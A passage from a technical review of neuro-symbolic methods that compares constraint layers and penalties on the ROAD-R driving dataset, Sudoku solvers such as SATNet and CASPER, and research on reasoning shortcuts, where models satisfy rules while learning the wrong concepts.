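| Semantic probabilistic layer | 65% → 100% | F1 0.27 → 0.31 |

Every layer and solver achieves full compliance by design, but the penalties' results vary much more. In the 2022 experiments, the fuzzy losses hardly reduced the number of violating predictions, even though they target violations directly. In the 2026 experiments, the semantic loss removed nearly half of the violations. Its effect varies widely across other tasks. Bortolotti and colleagues found that it raised compliance from 6% to 88% on a task that involves ranking types of sushi, but only from 19% to 21% on one that involves comparing patterns of coloured shapes.

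In the four RCGRU rows, the Łukasiewicz loss accounts for 1.00 of the 1.03 points of accuracy that the combined method gained, and the solver for the other 0.03. The solver accounts for all of the compliance. Enforcing the constraints on a finished network therefore improved accuracy very little, although papers on constraints often claim that they improve it. Results for the other detectors are similar. Correcting as few labels as possible made all six detectors less accurate, by 0.16 to 0.40 points, while the weighted solver changed their accuracy by 0 to 0.18 points. The NeuPSL gain of 0.004 comes from a single run, and Dickens and colleagues do not present it as an improvement.

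Using the constraints during training helps more, though not reliably. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested three fuzzy losses on six detectors. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 18 combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in one. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because each is the best result from three penalty weights. The solver results are the best from nine thresholds.

The amount of labelled data seems to matter a great deal. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, first had to reduce the memory needed to compute a fuzzy loss. The standard method stores a value for every combination of box, constraint and label, which they estimated would take over 100 gigabytes of graphics memory. Most constraints mention only two labels, so their version skips the rest and needs less than 25 gigabytes. They then trained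 RCGRU with different shares of the labelled data.

| Share of labels used | No constraints | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24.49 | 26.34 | 26.24 | 24.53 |
| 20% | 26.81 | 30.76 | 29.13 | 26.96 |
| 50% | 31.56 | 32.71 | 34.07 | 31.66 |
| 75% | 33.57 | 34.39 | 33.89 | 34.06 |
| 100% | 33.39 | 32.16 | 34.42 | 33.34 |

The Gödel loss added almost four points with a fifth of the labels but lowered the score by more than one point with all of them, when only the Łukasiewicz loss still helped. KBANN's starting rules were likewise most useful when examples were scarce. The network can also learn from unlabelled video through a penalty, since the penalty depends only on the network's scores. When Stoian and colleagues added as much unlabelled video as labelled, and switched the penalty on only after an initial phase of ordinary training, the product version's score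 rose from 24.53 to 27.24.

Small differences in this table are unreliable. The detector without constraints did slightly worse with all the labels than with 75% of them, so random variation or the training schedule can shift a result by a few tenths of a point. The figures are also each training run's best results on the validation videos, which were used because the test set is not public.

The layers that take part in training show larger gains on ROAD-R, of 1.5 points for CCN+ and 0.04 in F1 for the semantic probabilistic layer. Bortolotti and colleagues' other tasks suggest that such gains are common but far from automatic. Across their 18 tasks, F1 was higher with the layer than without constraints on eight, equal on seven and lower on three. The largest gain was from 0.71 to 0.98, on multiplying handwritten digits. The largest loss was from 0.52 to 0.35, on sorting photographs into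 100 classes, where the only constraint is that each photograph belongs to exactly one class. (The networks with and without the layer also had different final stages, which may explain part of these differences.)

The evidence suggests that training a network with constraints can improve its accuracy, especially when labels are scarce. Enforcing the constraints after training makes the outputs comply with the rules but leaves accuracy about the same.

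### When the layer removes the correct label

If the light in the example is really red, the correction makes the output more dangerous. The detector scored red at 0.6 and green at 0.7, so the layer removes red and reports green, which satisfies the constraint. A car's control system could have detected that "red and green" was impossible and slowed the car, but "green" alone contains no such contradiction.

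The simple layer also leaves green's score at 0.7, which overstates the evidence. Once the impossible combination is ruled out, the semantic probabilistic layer's calculation gives green alone a probability of 0.48, so by the detector's own scores the corrected answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This assumes that the scores are independent and that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance, which is often untrue of neural networks. A designer could keep the warning by passing on the original scores or by flagging every prediction that the layer changed.

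Which label is removed depends on the method. The solver that makes the fewest changes has no basis for choosing, since removing either colour is one change. It ignores the scores, which may be why it always reduced accuracy. The weighted solver could remove either label. If the detector's average precision is 0.5 on red lights and 0.4 on green ones, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for removing red and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for removing green. The solver therefore removes green, whereas the simple layer removed red. Both results fully comply with the constraint, so checking compliance does not show which is right.

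The constraints can't reveal the error across frames either, because each one applies to a single box in a single frame. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues describe a case in which the detector read a light as red and then as red and green. If a layer kept only green in the second frame, the light would appear to change from red to green, and both frames would still satisfy every constraint.

### Who makes sure that the constraints are true

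Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote a first list of constraints by hand, deleted those that followed from others, and kept only those that the human annotations never broke. This last step tests the constraints against annotations that contain errors. For example, an agent cannot move both towards the car and away from it at once, but some boxes have both labels by mistake. The researchers dropped the constraint instead of changing the data, partly to remain compatible with earlier work on ROAD. A network can therefore give this impossible pair of labels and still count as fully compliant. In a 2023 paper with Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues argue for writing requirements before collecting the data, so that the requirements can expose such errors while annotators are still working.

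One of ROAD-R's 243 constraints says "A cyclist cannot brake." The dataset defines "brake" as an agent slowing down with its brake lights lit, so the constraint makes sense as a description of how annotators used the label, even though real cyclists can brake. If a detector correctly gave high scores to both "cyclist" and "brake" for a cyclist slowing down ahead, a layer that enforces the constraints would have to remove one of the labels.

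Another constraint on the list says that only cyclists and various vehicles can brake. A solver would accept both constraints, even though they sound contradictory, because both hold as long as no cyclist ever brakes. Giunchiglia and colleagues used a solver to check the constraints against each other and find redundant ones, but such a check cannot reveal that one of them is untrue.

It also does not show that the list is complete, and Giunchiglia and colleagues say that theirs may not be. The four-line example file that Stoian and colleagues give for PiShield has a gap. Its outputs are "traffic light", "red", "yellow" and "green". One line requires every traffic light to have a colour, and the other three forbid a traffic light from having two colours. All four lines hold automatically if the output "traffic light" is off, so a prediction of "red and green, but no traffic light" passes.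 ROAD-R closes this gap by forbidding red and green together in any box.

Since writing constraints takes expertise, Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models could do it from plain English descriptions. They gave the models the labels and their meanings, so the models only had to write the logic. The best of the models they tried in full systems, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, produced a formula equivalent to the human one on 16 of 18 tasks. On ROAD-R, one of the two exceptions, its formula allowed only 3% more label combinations than the human one, but it wrongly allowed some and wrongly forbade others.

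The faulty formula did no harm when used as a training penalty. Compliance with the original constraints was 82%, against 81% with the human formula, and F1 was 0.29 against 0.28. In the semantic probabilistic layer, F1 fell from 0.31 to 0.22. This difference is to be expected, because a network trained with a penalty can still learn from the examples that a rule is wrong, whereas the layer can never output a combination that its formula forbids. But the errors in the formula may not explain the whole drop, because F1 also fell by 0.09 on one of the shape-comparison tasks, where the model's formula was equivalent to the human one.

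The wording of the description mattered more. When Bortolotti and colleagues described the ROAD-R constraints less explicitly, the model's formula permitted about 77 times as many combinations as the original. Using this formula as a penalty raised compliance by one percentage point instead of 16.

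## Sudoku: learning constraints, enforcing them and reading them out

Sudoku has become a standard test for neuro-symbolic systems because its rules are exact and complete, so researchers can tell whether a system has learned them and whether it obeys them. Traffic constraints such as "a cyclist cannot brake", by contrast, depend on how annotators used their labels, and nobody can be sure that a list of them is complete. In Sudoku, the player gets a 9 × 9 grid with some digits filled in (the givens) and must complete it so that every row, column and each of the nine 3 × 3 boxes contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once.

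The test is also strict, because one wrong digit makes the whole board wrong. A network that got each cell right 99% of the time would solve only 44% of boards if its errors were independent. Researchers therefore usually report board accuracy, the share of boards with all 81 cells right.

In symbolic Sudoku, the program receives the givens as digits, while in visual Sudoku it must first read them from images of handwritten digits, usually from a standard collection called MNIST. A proper Sudoku has exactly one solution, so a completed symbolic board that keeps the givens and follows the rules must be that solution. A checker can confirm this without knowing the answer. In visual Sudoku, the checker has only the network's own readings of the images, which may be wrong.

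### SATNet: a layer that learns its own clauses

*SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) presented a network layer that learns the rules from solved puzzles instead of having a designer supply them. It builds on maximum satisfiability (MAXSAT), the problem of finding truth values that satisfy as many clauses as possible. A clause is a list of statements joined by "or", some of which may be negated. A Sudoku board needs 729 statements, nine for each cell, such as "row 2, column 5 contains a 7".

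Each clause can be written as a row of 729 coefficients, one per statement. A coefficient is 1 if its statement appears in the clause without "not", −1 if it appears with "not", and 0 if it is absent. With true coded as 1 and false as −1, a clause holds if at least one coefficient multiplied by its statement's truth value is positive. For example, the clause "the first cell is not 5 or the second cell is not 5" has two coefficients of −1 and 727 zeros.

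A conventional solver takes the coefficients as fixed and searches for the truth values. SATNet also learns the coefficients. Training can't work with answers that jump between true and false, so SATNet relaxes the problem by letting coefficients take fractional values and replacing each truth value with an arrow of length 1, which can point anywhere between the direction for "true" and the direction for "false". To solve a board, the layer fixes the arrows for the givens, turns the others one at a time until they fit the clauses as well as possible, and converts their final directions into probabilities. The designer chooses the number of clauses and can add auxiliary variables, which have no assigned meaning and act as working memory.

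The original experiments used 9,000 boards for training and 1,000 for testing, with an average of 36.2 givens per board. SATNet solved 98.3% of the symbolic test boards. With a convolutional network (a type suited to images) reading the digits, it solved 63.2% of the visual ones. Wang and colleagues put the best possible visual score at 74.8%, the probability that a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy gets all 36.2 givens right.

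### The leaked digit labels

In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, first presented in 2020, Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023) found in the published code that training had supplied the network with the identity of the digit in each image. The visual result had attracted attention because the network seemed to have been trained without this information.

SATNet outputs the whole board, including the givens, and the code compared all of it with the solved board. This does no harm in symbolic Sudoku, because the givens pass through the layer unchanged and are always right. In visual Sudoku, the image reader's prediction for each given passes through instead, so the comparison gives the image reader the correct label for every image. In successful runs, the image reader therefore learned to recognise digits first, while board accuracy stayed at zero for a few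 passes through the data, and the SATNet layer started to learn Sudoku only after that.

Chang and colleagues removed the leak by leaving the givens out of the comparison. Symbolic accuracy stayed at 97.6%, but visual accuracy fell to 0%, even on the training boards, and the reader never did better than chance. They also ran the original code, with the leak, using 10 random seeds. Eight runs failed completely. The average test accuracy across all 10 was 11.9%, so the two successful runs must have averaged about 60%.

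SATNet did learn to solve symbolic Sudoku from examples, and this criticism does not affect that result. But it did not work out by itself which symbol each image stood for, which is the grounding problem. Anyone who has the digit labels could first use them to train a network to read the digits, and Chang and colleagues recommend this over leaking the labels through the layer.

They also devised a much easier test, in which the system is given one digit image and must switch on the matching one of ten output variables. Some versions of SATNet did no better than chance even on this. Others reached 99%, but only after careful tuning. For instance, the image reader had to learn more slowly than the SATNet layer, and adding too many auxiliary variables made learning fail altogether.

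### Matching nine groups of images to nine digits

The rules of Sudoku treat all digits alike. Swapping every 3 with every 7 on a correct board gives another correct board, so the rules alone cannot determine which images are 3s and which are 7s. The solved cells can help. If the blanks in a row contain 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9, the three images in that row must show 3, 7 and 8, and other rows narrow down which image is which. But the system needs the rules to make this inference, and it cannot learn them without reading the digits.

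Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, found a way into this circle. They kept the labels of the givens out of the data entirely and trained the system in three stages:

1. A network called InfoGAN sorts the images into nine groups by appearance, without any labels. A smaller network then learns to reproduce the grouping.
2. The SATNet layer trains on group numbers instead of digits. A special loss compares where each group number appears in the layer's output with where each digit appears in the solved cells, and so finds the best match among the 362,880 possible ones. Once the match is clear, Topan and colleagues fix it and continue with ordinary training.
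3. An extra "proofreading" layer in front of SATNet trains on its own, which raises board accuracy by two percentage points.

In the second stage, the system got only 22.3% of cells right, about twice the chance level, but that was enough to identify which digit each group represented. The final board accuracy was 64.8%, compared with 66.5% for the original SATNet with leaked labels and 0% without them.

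Topan and colleagues also traced the failing seeds partly to a small bug in the code that calculates training corrections, so the eight failures out of 10 are weak evidence against SATNet's design. The 0% result is stronger evidence because it remained after they fixed the bug.

The repair works only if the first stage puts at least about 88% of the images in the right group, and four of 10 InfoGAN runs fell short of that. Handwritten digits are also a favourable case, because images of the same digit look alike and the designers know that there are nine kinds. Pictures that differ in less obvious ways would be harder to sort.

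Most of the remaining errors probably come from reading the images. The repaired system read 98.9% of the givens correctly, but a single misread given usually leads to a wrong solution. Topan and colleagues tested this by changing one given in each symbolic board. SATNet's accuracy fell from 96.6% to 3.2% when the altered puzzle still had a solution, and to zero when it did not. In principle, a contradiction such as two 5s in the same row reveals a misreading, but SATNet failed to use this information.

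### Constraints in a form that people can read

Even when SATNet solves symbolic boards, it stores the rules as a matrix of fractional coefficients that nobody can read as "each row contains every digit". Later work on extracting rules from SATNet includes *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet* (2023). In *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead had their system learn constraints in readable form from the start.

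Each constraint sets a minimum and a maximum for how many of a chosen group of statements are true. For example, "exactly one of the nine statements that put a 5 in row 1 is true". Sudoku needs 324 such constraints: 81 so that each cell holds one digit, and 81 each for the rows, columns and boxes. The same rules need at least 8,829 constraints when written as ordinary clauses.

The method learns the constraints and trains the image reader together, without labels for the givens. In each round of training, the reader predicts the digits. The method then adjusts the constraints to fit those predictions and the solved cells, corrects the predictions towards digits that satisfy the constraints, and trains the reader on the corrected digits.

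A statement either belongs to a constraint or doesn't, which again makes gradual learning difficult. Li and colleagues represent membership as a number u between 0 and 1 and add a penalty proportional to u − u², which is zero when u is 0 or 1 and highest when u is 0.5. They increase this penalty during training, which pushes every u to 0 or 1. A second penalty keeps each constraint near its own random starting point, because otherwise many constraints become identical. Without the first penalty, the system solved no boards, and without the second it never solved more than 3.9% of a test set.

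After Li and colleagues removed the redundant learned constraints, 324 remained, and these matched the true constraints of Sudoku one to one. An ordinary solver, Z3, can then use them to complete a board, and it gets the right answer whenever the reader has read the images correctly.

The best evidence that this matters comes from a different kind of board. The table gives the percentage of visual boards that each system read and solved without error. The RRN boards are harder than SATNet's, with 17 to 34 givens instead of 31 to 42.

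| System | SATNet boards | RRN boards | Trained on SATNet boards, tested on RRN boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATNet with the 2021 repair | 67.3% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Recurrent transformer (L1R32H4) | 90.5% | 65.7% | 21.3% |
| Learned explicit constraints | 95.5% | 93.1% | 93.9% |

Sudoku's rules don't depend on the number of givens, so a system that has learned them should also solve boards with fewer givens. The repaired SATNet mostly failed to do this in the last column's test. It read all the givens correctly on 80.8% of boards but solved only 1.4%, so its weakness there was in the learned rules rather than in its reading.

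Li and colleagues could confirm the match only because they already knew the rules. If nobody knew them, someone would have to judge each constraint on its merits. The method also suits Sudoku unusually well because it favours constraints that fix an exact number, as all of Sudoku's do, whereas a plain "x or y" needs extra variables. The system was also tested on planning routes through real street scenes, which it learned only from example routes. There, 32.8% of its routes hit an obstacle on one dataset and 57.8% on another. A network trained with labelled obstacles did only somewhat better, at 28.3% and 52.9%.

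The constraints are readable because they were never stored in hidden units, so reading them out is also not back-translation in the sense of the KBANN experiments. The image reader is still an ordinary network, and the 324 constraints do not describe anything inside it.

### CASPER: the highest-scoring value that is still allowed

When the rules are known, the remaining problem is making a network obey them. The earlier colour example showed how the constraint layer CASPER, from November 2026, does this for a single choice. Linked choices are harder, because an early choice can leave a later one with no allowed value.

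Suppose three cells, A, B and C, must hold different digits from 1 to 3, and C can only be 1 or 2. If the layer picks 1 for A and 2 for B, no digit is left for C. CASPER prevents this by compiling the constraints in advance, working backwards from the last cell. For C, it finds the combinations of earlier choices that would rule out all of C's values and adds a constraint against each one. Here, it forbids "A is 1 and B is 2" and "A is 2 and B is 1". It then does the same for B.

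When the network produces its scores, CASPER goes through the cells in order. Suppose the network scores 1 highest for A and 2 highest for B. The layer keeps 1 for A. The compiled constraints now leave only 3 for B, so the layer changes B's scores by about the smallest amount that puts 3 on top. C then has to be 2. Konathala and colleagues prove that at least one allowed value always remains if the constraints can be satisfied, and that the layer always picks the allowed value with the highest original score. But the layer never revises an earlier choice, so if the 1 in A is wrong, it changes B and C to fit that error.

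Sudoku's cells are too tightly linked for this procedure. Each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, and compilation time can grow exponentially with the number of links. Konathala and colleagues therefore compiled the rule "all nine digits are different" separately for each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. The guarantee holds for each group alone but not for the whole board, because removing a duplicate from a row can create one in a column.

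The CASPER layer was tested on SATNet's visual Sudoku boards, with 500 held out for the test, in a four-part pipeline. One network reads the images, a second fills in the board, and a third blanks out cells that look unreliable. A conventional solver written in the logic language Prolog then completes the board. CASPER corrects the scores from the second network. It was compared with CTSketch, which replaces the rules with a compressed approximation, and A-NeSI, which trains another network to estimate whether the rules hold.

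| Method | Boards right after the second network | Boards right after the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| CTSketch | 25.2% | 81.0% |
| CASPER | 66.0% | 84.7% |

The headline figures, 66% for CASPER and 25% for the others, come from the middle of the pipeline, where CASPER's boards have already had a correction and the others have not. The Prolog solver then closes most of the gap, leaving CASPER 3.7 points ahead at the end. The results were similar when a fine-tuned language model, Qwen2.5-14B, filled in the boards. CASPER led 65.3% to 25.6% in the middle and 81.8% to 80.0% at the end.

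### Valid answers that are wrong

The Prolog solver follows the rules exactly, yet the pipeline still fails on 15% of boards. A board can satisfy every constraint and still be wrong. For example, exchanging the 3s and 7s in a correct board produces another board that obeys the rules for rows, columns and boxes, and every correct board has 362,879 such relabelled versions. Only the givens determine which valid board is the right one, and the pipeline gets the givens only from its image reader.

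Suppose the reader mistakes a 1 for a 7. If this puts two 7s in a row, the solver can detect the contradiction. If the third network blanks out the cell, the solver can work out the correct digit from the rest. But if the false 7 fits with the other digits, the solver returns a perfect solution to a different puzzle. Blanking out more cells does not solve the problem, since a board with fewer givens has more valid completions. And if a reader confused two digits consistently, no board would ever break a rule. (The theory of such wrong groundings has mostly grown out of simpler tasks than Sudoku.)

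The difference between validity and correctness is even clearer in CASPER's other two benchmarks. In the first, the network receives a map from the computer game Warcraft II and must find the path between opposite corners that has the lowest total weight. Each grass tile adds 0.8 and each water tile adds 9.2.

| Method | 12 × 12: valid | 12 × 12: cheapest | 30 × 30: valid | 30 × 30: cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
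| Network without constraints | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

All of CASPER's paths on the large maps are valid, but only about one in eight has the lowest possible total weight. Another 28% exceed that minimum by at most a tenth. Konathala and colleagues blame the network's perception for most of the rest. The network tends to find the right part of the map but ranks neighbouring routes badly, and no layer can recover information that the scores don't contain.

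Nearly all of the benefit comes from enforcing the constraints on the finished network. Adding CASPER only after training produced the lowest-weight path on 78.3% of the small maps, while a network trained with CASPER did no better than one without constraints once the layer was removed. On ROAD-R, enforcement after training made the outputs satisfy the constraints but barely changed accuracy. The results probably differ because ROAD-R scores each label separately, whereas a single gap makes a whole path count as a failure. A small repair to a path can therefore turn a failure into a success.

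The comparison leaves out one obvious approach, in which the network estimates the cost of each tile and a standard algorithm finds the shortest path. This always returns a valid path, so it would be the first thing to try for someone who just needs a route. Konathala and colleagues call it a strong alternative, but they were studying networks that predict the path directly.

The other benchmark is arithmetic with handwritten digits. The network reads a set of digits and separately predicts their total. With 16 digits, the plain network's total matches the digits it read 4.3% of the time. Applying CASPER afterwards makes them match every time and raises the share of correct totals from 4.3% to 84%. With 1,024 digits, the total still always matches the digits read, but only 2.4% of totals are correct because the network nearly always misreads some digits. CTSketch gets a similar 2.3%, and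 its totals also always match because it adds up the digits it reads. On adding two 100-digit numbers, an approximate method called DeepSoftLog scores 28.0%, compared with 13.8% for CASPER.

### The price of a guarantee

Exact reasoning over many linked choices takes a lot of computation, and designers can mostly choose only when to do it. Li and colleagues leave it to a solver that runs when the system is used. This is fast enough for Sudoku, but on a 20 × 20 map in the route-planning task, Z3 took more than two hours for some inputs. Constraint layers such as CCN+ and the semantic probabilistic layer do much of the computation beforehand, but still exceeded the limit of five seconds per training example on sums of 16 digits. Approximate methods like CTSketch handle large problems by giving up the guarantee of a valid output on tasks where they can't just compute the answer from their readings,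 as the invalid paths on the Warcraft maps show.

CASPER seems to avoid this trade-off partly by changing the problem. For Sudoku, Konathala and colleagues split the board into 27 groups and lost the joint guarantee. For the maps, they found that compilation was intractable if the constraints described which tiles belong to the path. They instead described a walk, with one variable for the position at each step, so each variable is linked only to the one before it. A walk can cross itself, so the program removes any loops at the end.

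Even this version took 32 hours to compile for the 30 × 30 maps. Ruling out positions that the walk could not occupy at a given step cut the time to 16 minutes. Konathala and colleagues say accurately that CASPER needs no engineering beyond writing down the constraints, but constraints written in the obvious way may be impossible to compile.

### Solvers that never receive the rules

Purely neural solvers have improved quickly without explicit constraints or a guarantee of correct solutions. The main test is Sudoku-Extreme, which has 1,000 hard symbolic puzzles for training and 422,786 for testing. Researchers expand the training set by making 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle.

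Two small models from 2025 solve Sudoku puzzles by applying the same small networks repeatedly. The hierarchical reasoning model (HRM), with 27 million weights, solved 55.0% of the test puzzles, and the tiny recursive model (TRM), with only 5 million, solved 87.4%. TRM keeps two internal states, one for its current answer and one for its working. It updates the working six times, then the answer once, and repeats the cycle. In the standard Sudoku set-up, this takes 21 network calls per segment, or 336 over the 16 segments of a full run. Training corrects the answer after every segment, so the model learns to improve an imperfect board.

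*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merges the two states into one. Some components of this state change quickly and others slowly, and the model reads the answer only from the slow ones. It reaches about 92% at its best. The paper also lists several successors of TRM with higher scores, though many of the best results come from running a model many times in parallel and choosing among its answers.

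| Solver | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Single-state version of TRM | about 92% |
| Probabilistic TRM | 98.75% |
| Denoising model with a persistent state | 99.90% |

These figures are not comparable with the visual results above, because the Sudoku-Extreme solvers receive the digits directly, while SATNet's and CASPER's puzzles are easier but have givens that the system might misread.

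How the recursive models reach their answers is less clear. HRM's split between fast and slow processing comes from ideas about the brain, but it may not be what makes the model work. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a plain transformer applied repeatedly solved up to 51.4% of 500 held-out puzzles, although its score had halved after two more training passes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that HRM's hierarchy contributes little. It also disputes the idea that HRM's repeated updates always settle into a stable state, because on some puzzles they don't.

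Some of these solvers are also limited to the board size they trained on. HRM and TRM cannot handle a 16 × 16 board after training on 9 × 9 ones, because the extra symbols never appeared in training. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) builds the symmetry between digits into the network, so that it treats all symbols alike and can handle larger boards. Li and colleagues' constraints are easy to read, but each one refers to particular cells and digits of a 9 × 9 board.

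Even a solver that is right 99.90% of the time fails on about 420 of the test puzzles. TRM estimates whether its current answer is correct, but that estimate is learned and can be wrong. On symbolic boards, the outside checker that Kong and colleagues propose would detect these failures, and their backup solver would solve the remaining puzzles.

Language models did very badly on these puzzles for a long time. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) lists a score of 0% on Sudoku-Extreme for every large reasoning model in its comparison, including DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Those scores come from the original papers on the recursive models, so they describe the language models of 2025, not late 2026. Such comparisons also tend to rule out the easiest method, which is to write the rules down for a conventional solver. A language model that can run code can do this instead of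 solving the Sudoku in its own internal states. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models*, for instance, tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS without letting it write a program or use symbolic search.

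## Digit sums and traffic lights: rules satisfied with the wrong concepts

An image reader that swapped every 3 with every 7 would never break a rule of Sudoku. Similar mistakes are possible wherever a network learns its concepts only from final answers. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys these mistakes, called reasoning shortcuts. A model that takes such a shortcut gives right answers that satisfy the rules, but its concepts mean the wrong things.

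### A car that stops for the wrong reason

BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam images labeled with what the car should do. In a simplified version of the task, a network detects pedestrians and red lights, and a fixed rule turns these concepts into an action: stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go. Training checks only whether the action is correct. Labeling the concepts would take extra work, so no training image is marked "pedestrian".

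The rule treats red lights and pedestrians alike, so a network that swaps the two concepts still gets every action right. The swap matters once another rule treats them differently. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road.

| In the image | Concepts from the swapped network | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
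|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | "pedestrian" | stop (right) | stop (should go) |
| Pedestrian only | "red light" | stop (right) | go (should stop) |
| Both | both | stop (right) | stop (right) |
| Neither | neither | go (right) | go (right) |

More training images of the same kind would not expose the swap, because the ordinary rule gives the right action in all four cases. The network's explanations would also be wrong, such as giving a red light as the reason for stopping when it had stopped for a pedestrian. The shortcut does no harm if users need only the action under the original rule.

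### What makes a shortcut possible

The formal definition of a shortcut separates what is in the image from what the network detects. Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image and α(g) the combination that the network assigns to that image. The rule, β, turns concepts into an answer. The network has taken a shortcut if α changes at least one combination but β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination in the training data.

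This lets us count shortcuts. Pedestrians and red lights can occur in four combinations, of which three mean "stop" and one means "go". A network can map each "stop" combination to any of the three without changing the action, but it must map the "go" combination to itself. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, and 26 of them are shortcuts. In general, each group of M combinations with the same answer multiplies the number of mappings by M to the power of M.

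Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to the rule, the training data, the loss and the design of the network. A rule that gave a different answer for each combination of concept values would prevent shortcuts. For example, if the answer were twice the first concept plus the second, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the four combinations would give 0, 1, 2 and 3.

Training data can rule out wrong concepts that the rule alone allows. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be right. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, leaves only the correct reading. The 5 must be 5 because 5 + 5 = 10. Then 4 + 5 = 9 determines the 4, 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 3, and 3 + 2 = 5 determines the 2.

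The loss matters because it normally measures only the final answers. A designer can add a reconstruction term, which penalises the network if a second network cannot redraw the image from the first network's concepts. This discourages the first network from reading two different digits as the same one, since its concepts would then lack the information needed to redraw both correctly. Swapping two digits loses no information, so the term does not discourage it.

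The network's design determines which mappings from images to bits it can learn. For example, a task might be to tell whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that reads both bits at once can learn 16 mappings that always give the right answer, but 15 of them misread some of the bits. If the same reader handles each bit separately, the only wrong mapping left is the one that swaps 0 and 1.

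For ordinary addition, a single reader of this kind has no shortcuts if the training data includes every pair of equal digits, because their sums (0, 2, 4, ..., 18) are all different. Even then, the bound on the share of misread digits is proportional to the square root of the share of wrong sums, so making wrong sums a hundred times rarer lowers the bound by only a factor of ten.

### Two sums and eight mappings

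In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint problem. In their main example, a network has four outputs, here called A, B, C and D, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The only constraints are that A + D = 3, that B + C = 3, and that each digit belongs to exactly one output.

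Two different digits from this set add up to 3 only if they are 0 and 3 or 1 and 2. One constraint must therefore use 0 and 3, and the other 1 and 2. There are two ways to assign the pairs to the constraints and two ways to order each pair, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mappings. In the order A, B, C, D, they are 0123, 0213, 3120, 3210, 1032, 1302, 2031 and 2301. Only the first is correct, so the other seven are shortcuts.

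Suppose someone now labels B as 1. Then C must be 2, and A and D must be 0 and 3 in either order, so two mappings remain. (The paper's introduction gives four, which is the count if outputs may share a digit.) A second label, on A or D, determines the mapping. One label could never be enough, because it has only four possible values and there are eight mappings to tell apart.

Swapping two concepts at a time and checking whether the constraints still hold can miss shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues prove that if no shortcuts exist, every such swap must break a constraint, but every swap can also break a constraint when shortcuts do exist. Suppose there are three outputs, and each must be one higher than the last, with 0 following 2. The mappings 012, 120 and 201 all satisfy this, yet swapping any two digits in any of them breaks a constraint. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026)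 builds on this analysis, in which shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry, such as this rotation, count as the same failure under different labels.

The search for shortcuts can become very hard on larger problems. Deciding that no shortcut exists is coNP-complete, like Wurm's problem of proving a rule for a ReLU network. Anyone shown a shortcut can quickly check that it satisfies the constraints, but nobody knows of a similarly short proof that works in general when none exists. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Finding the smallest set of labels that removes every shortcut, from a given list of candidates, is NP-hard. These results describe the worst case, and many practical problems are easier.

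### Searching for shortcuts before training

The checking algorithm of Takemura and colleagues uses answer set programming, in which a programmer states conditions and a solver lists everything that satisfies them. The algorithm first confirms that the intended mapping satisfies the constraints, then excludes that mapping and uses the solver to search for others. If there are none, the constraints determine the concepts. Otherwise, each mapping the solver finds is a shortcut.

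The repair algorithm picks one of these shortcuts, finds an output where it differs from the intended mapping, and adds a constraint that fixes that output to its intended concept. It then runs the check again. Each round removes at least one shortcut, so there are at most as many rounds as shortcuts. The four-digit example takes two rounds.

Takemura and colleagues tested both algorithms on eight tasks from rsbench, a 2024 collection of tasks for studying reasoning shortcuts. Tasks whose names begin with MNIST use handwritten digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR use geometric shapes, and BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA concern driving. The solver stopped counting at 10,000. The last column gives the number of outputs the repair algorithm had to fix when outputs could share a concept.

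| Task | Outputs | Shortcuts if outputs may share a concept | Shortcuts if they may not | Outputs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky (reduced) | 8 | 10,000 or more | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 10,000 or more | 5,759 | failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | 21 |
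| SDD-OIA | 21 | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more | failed |

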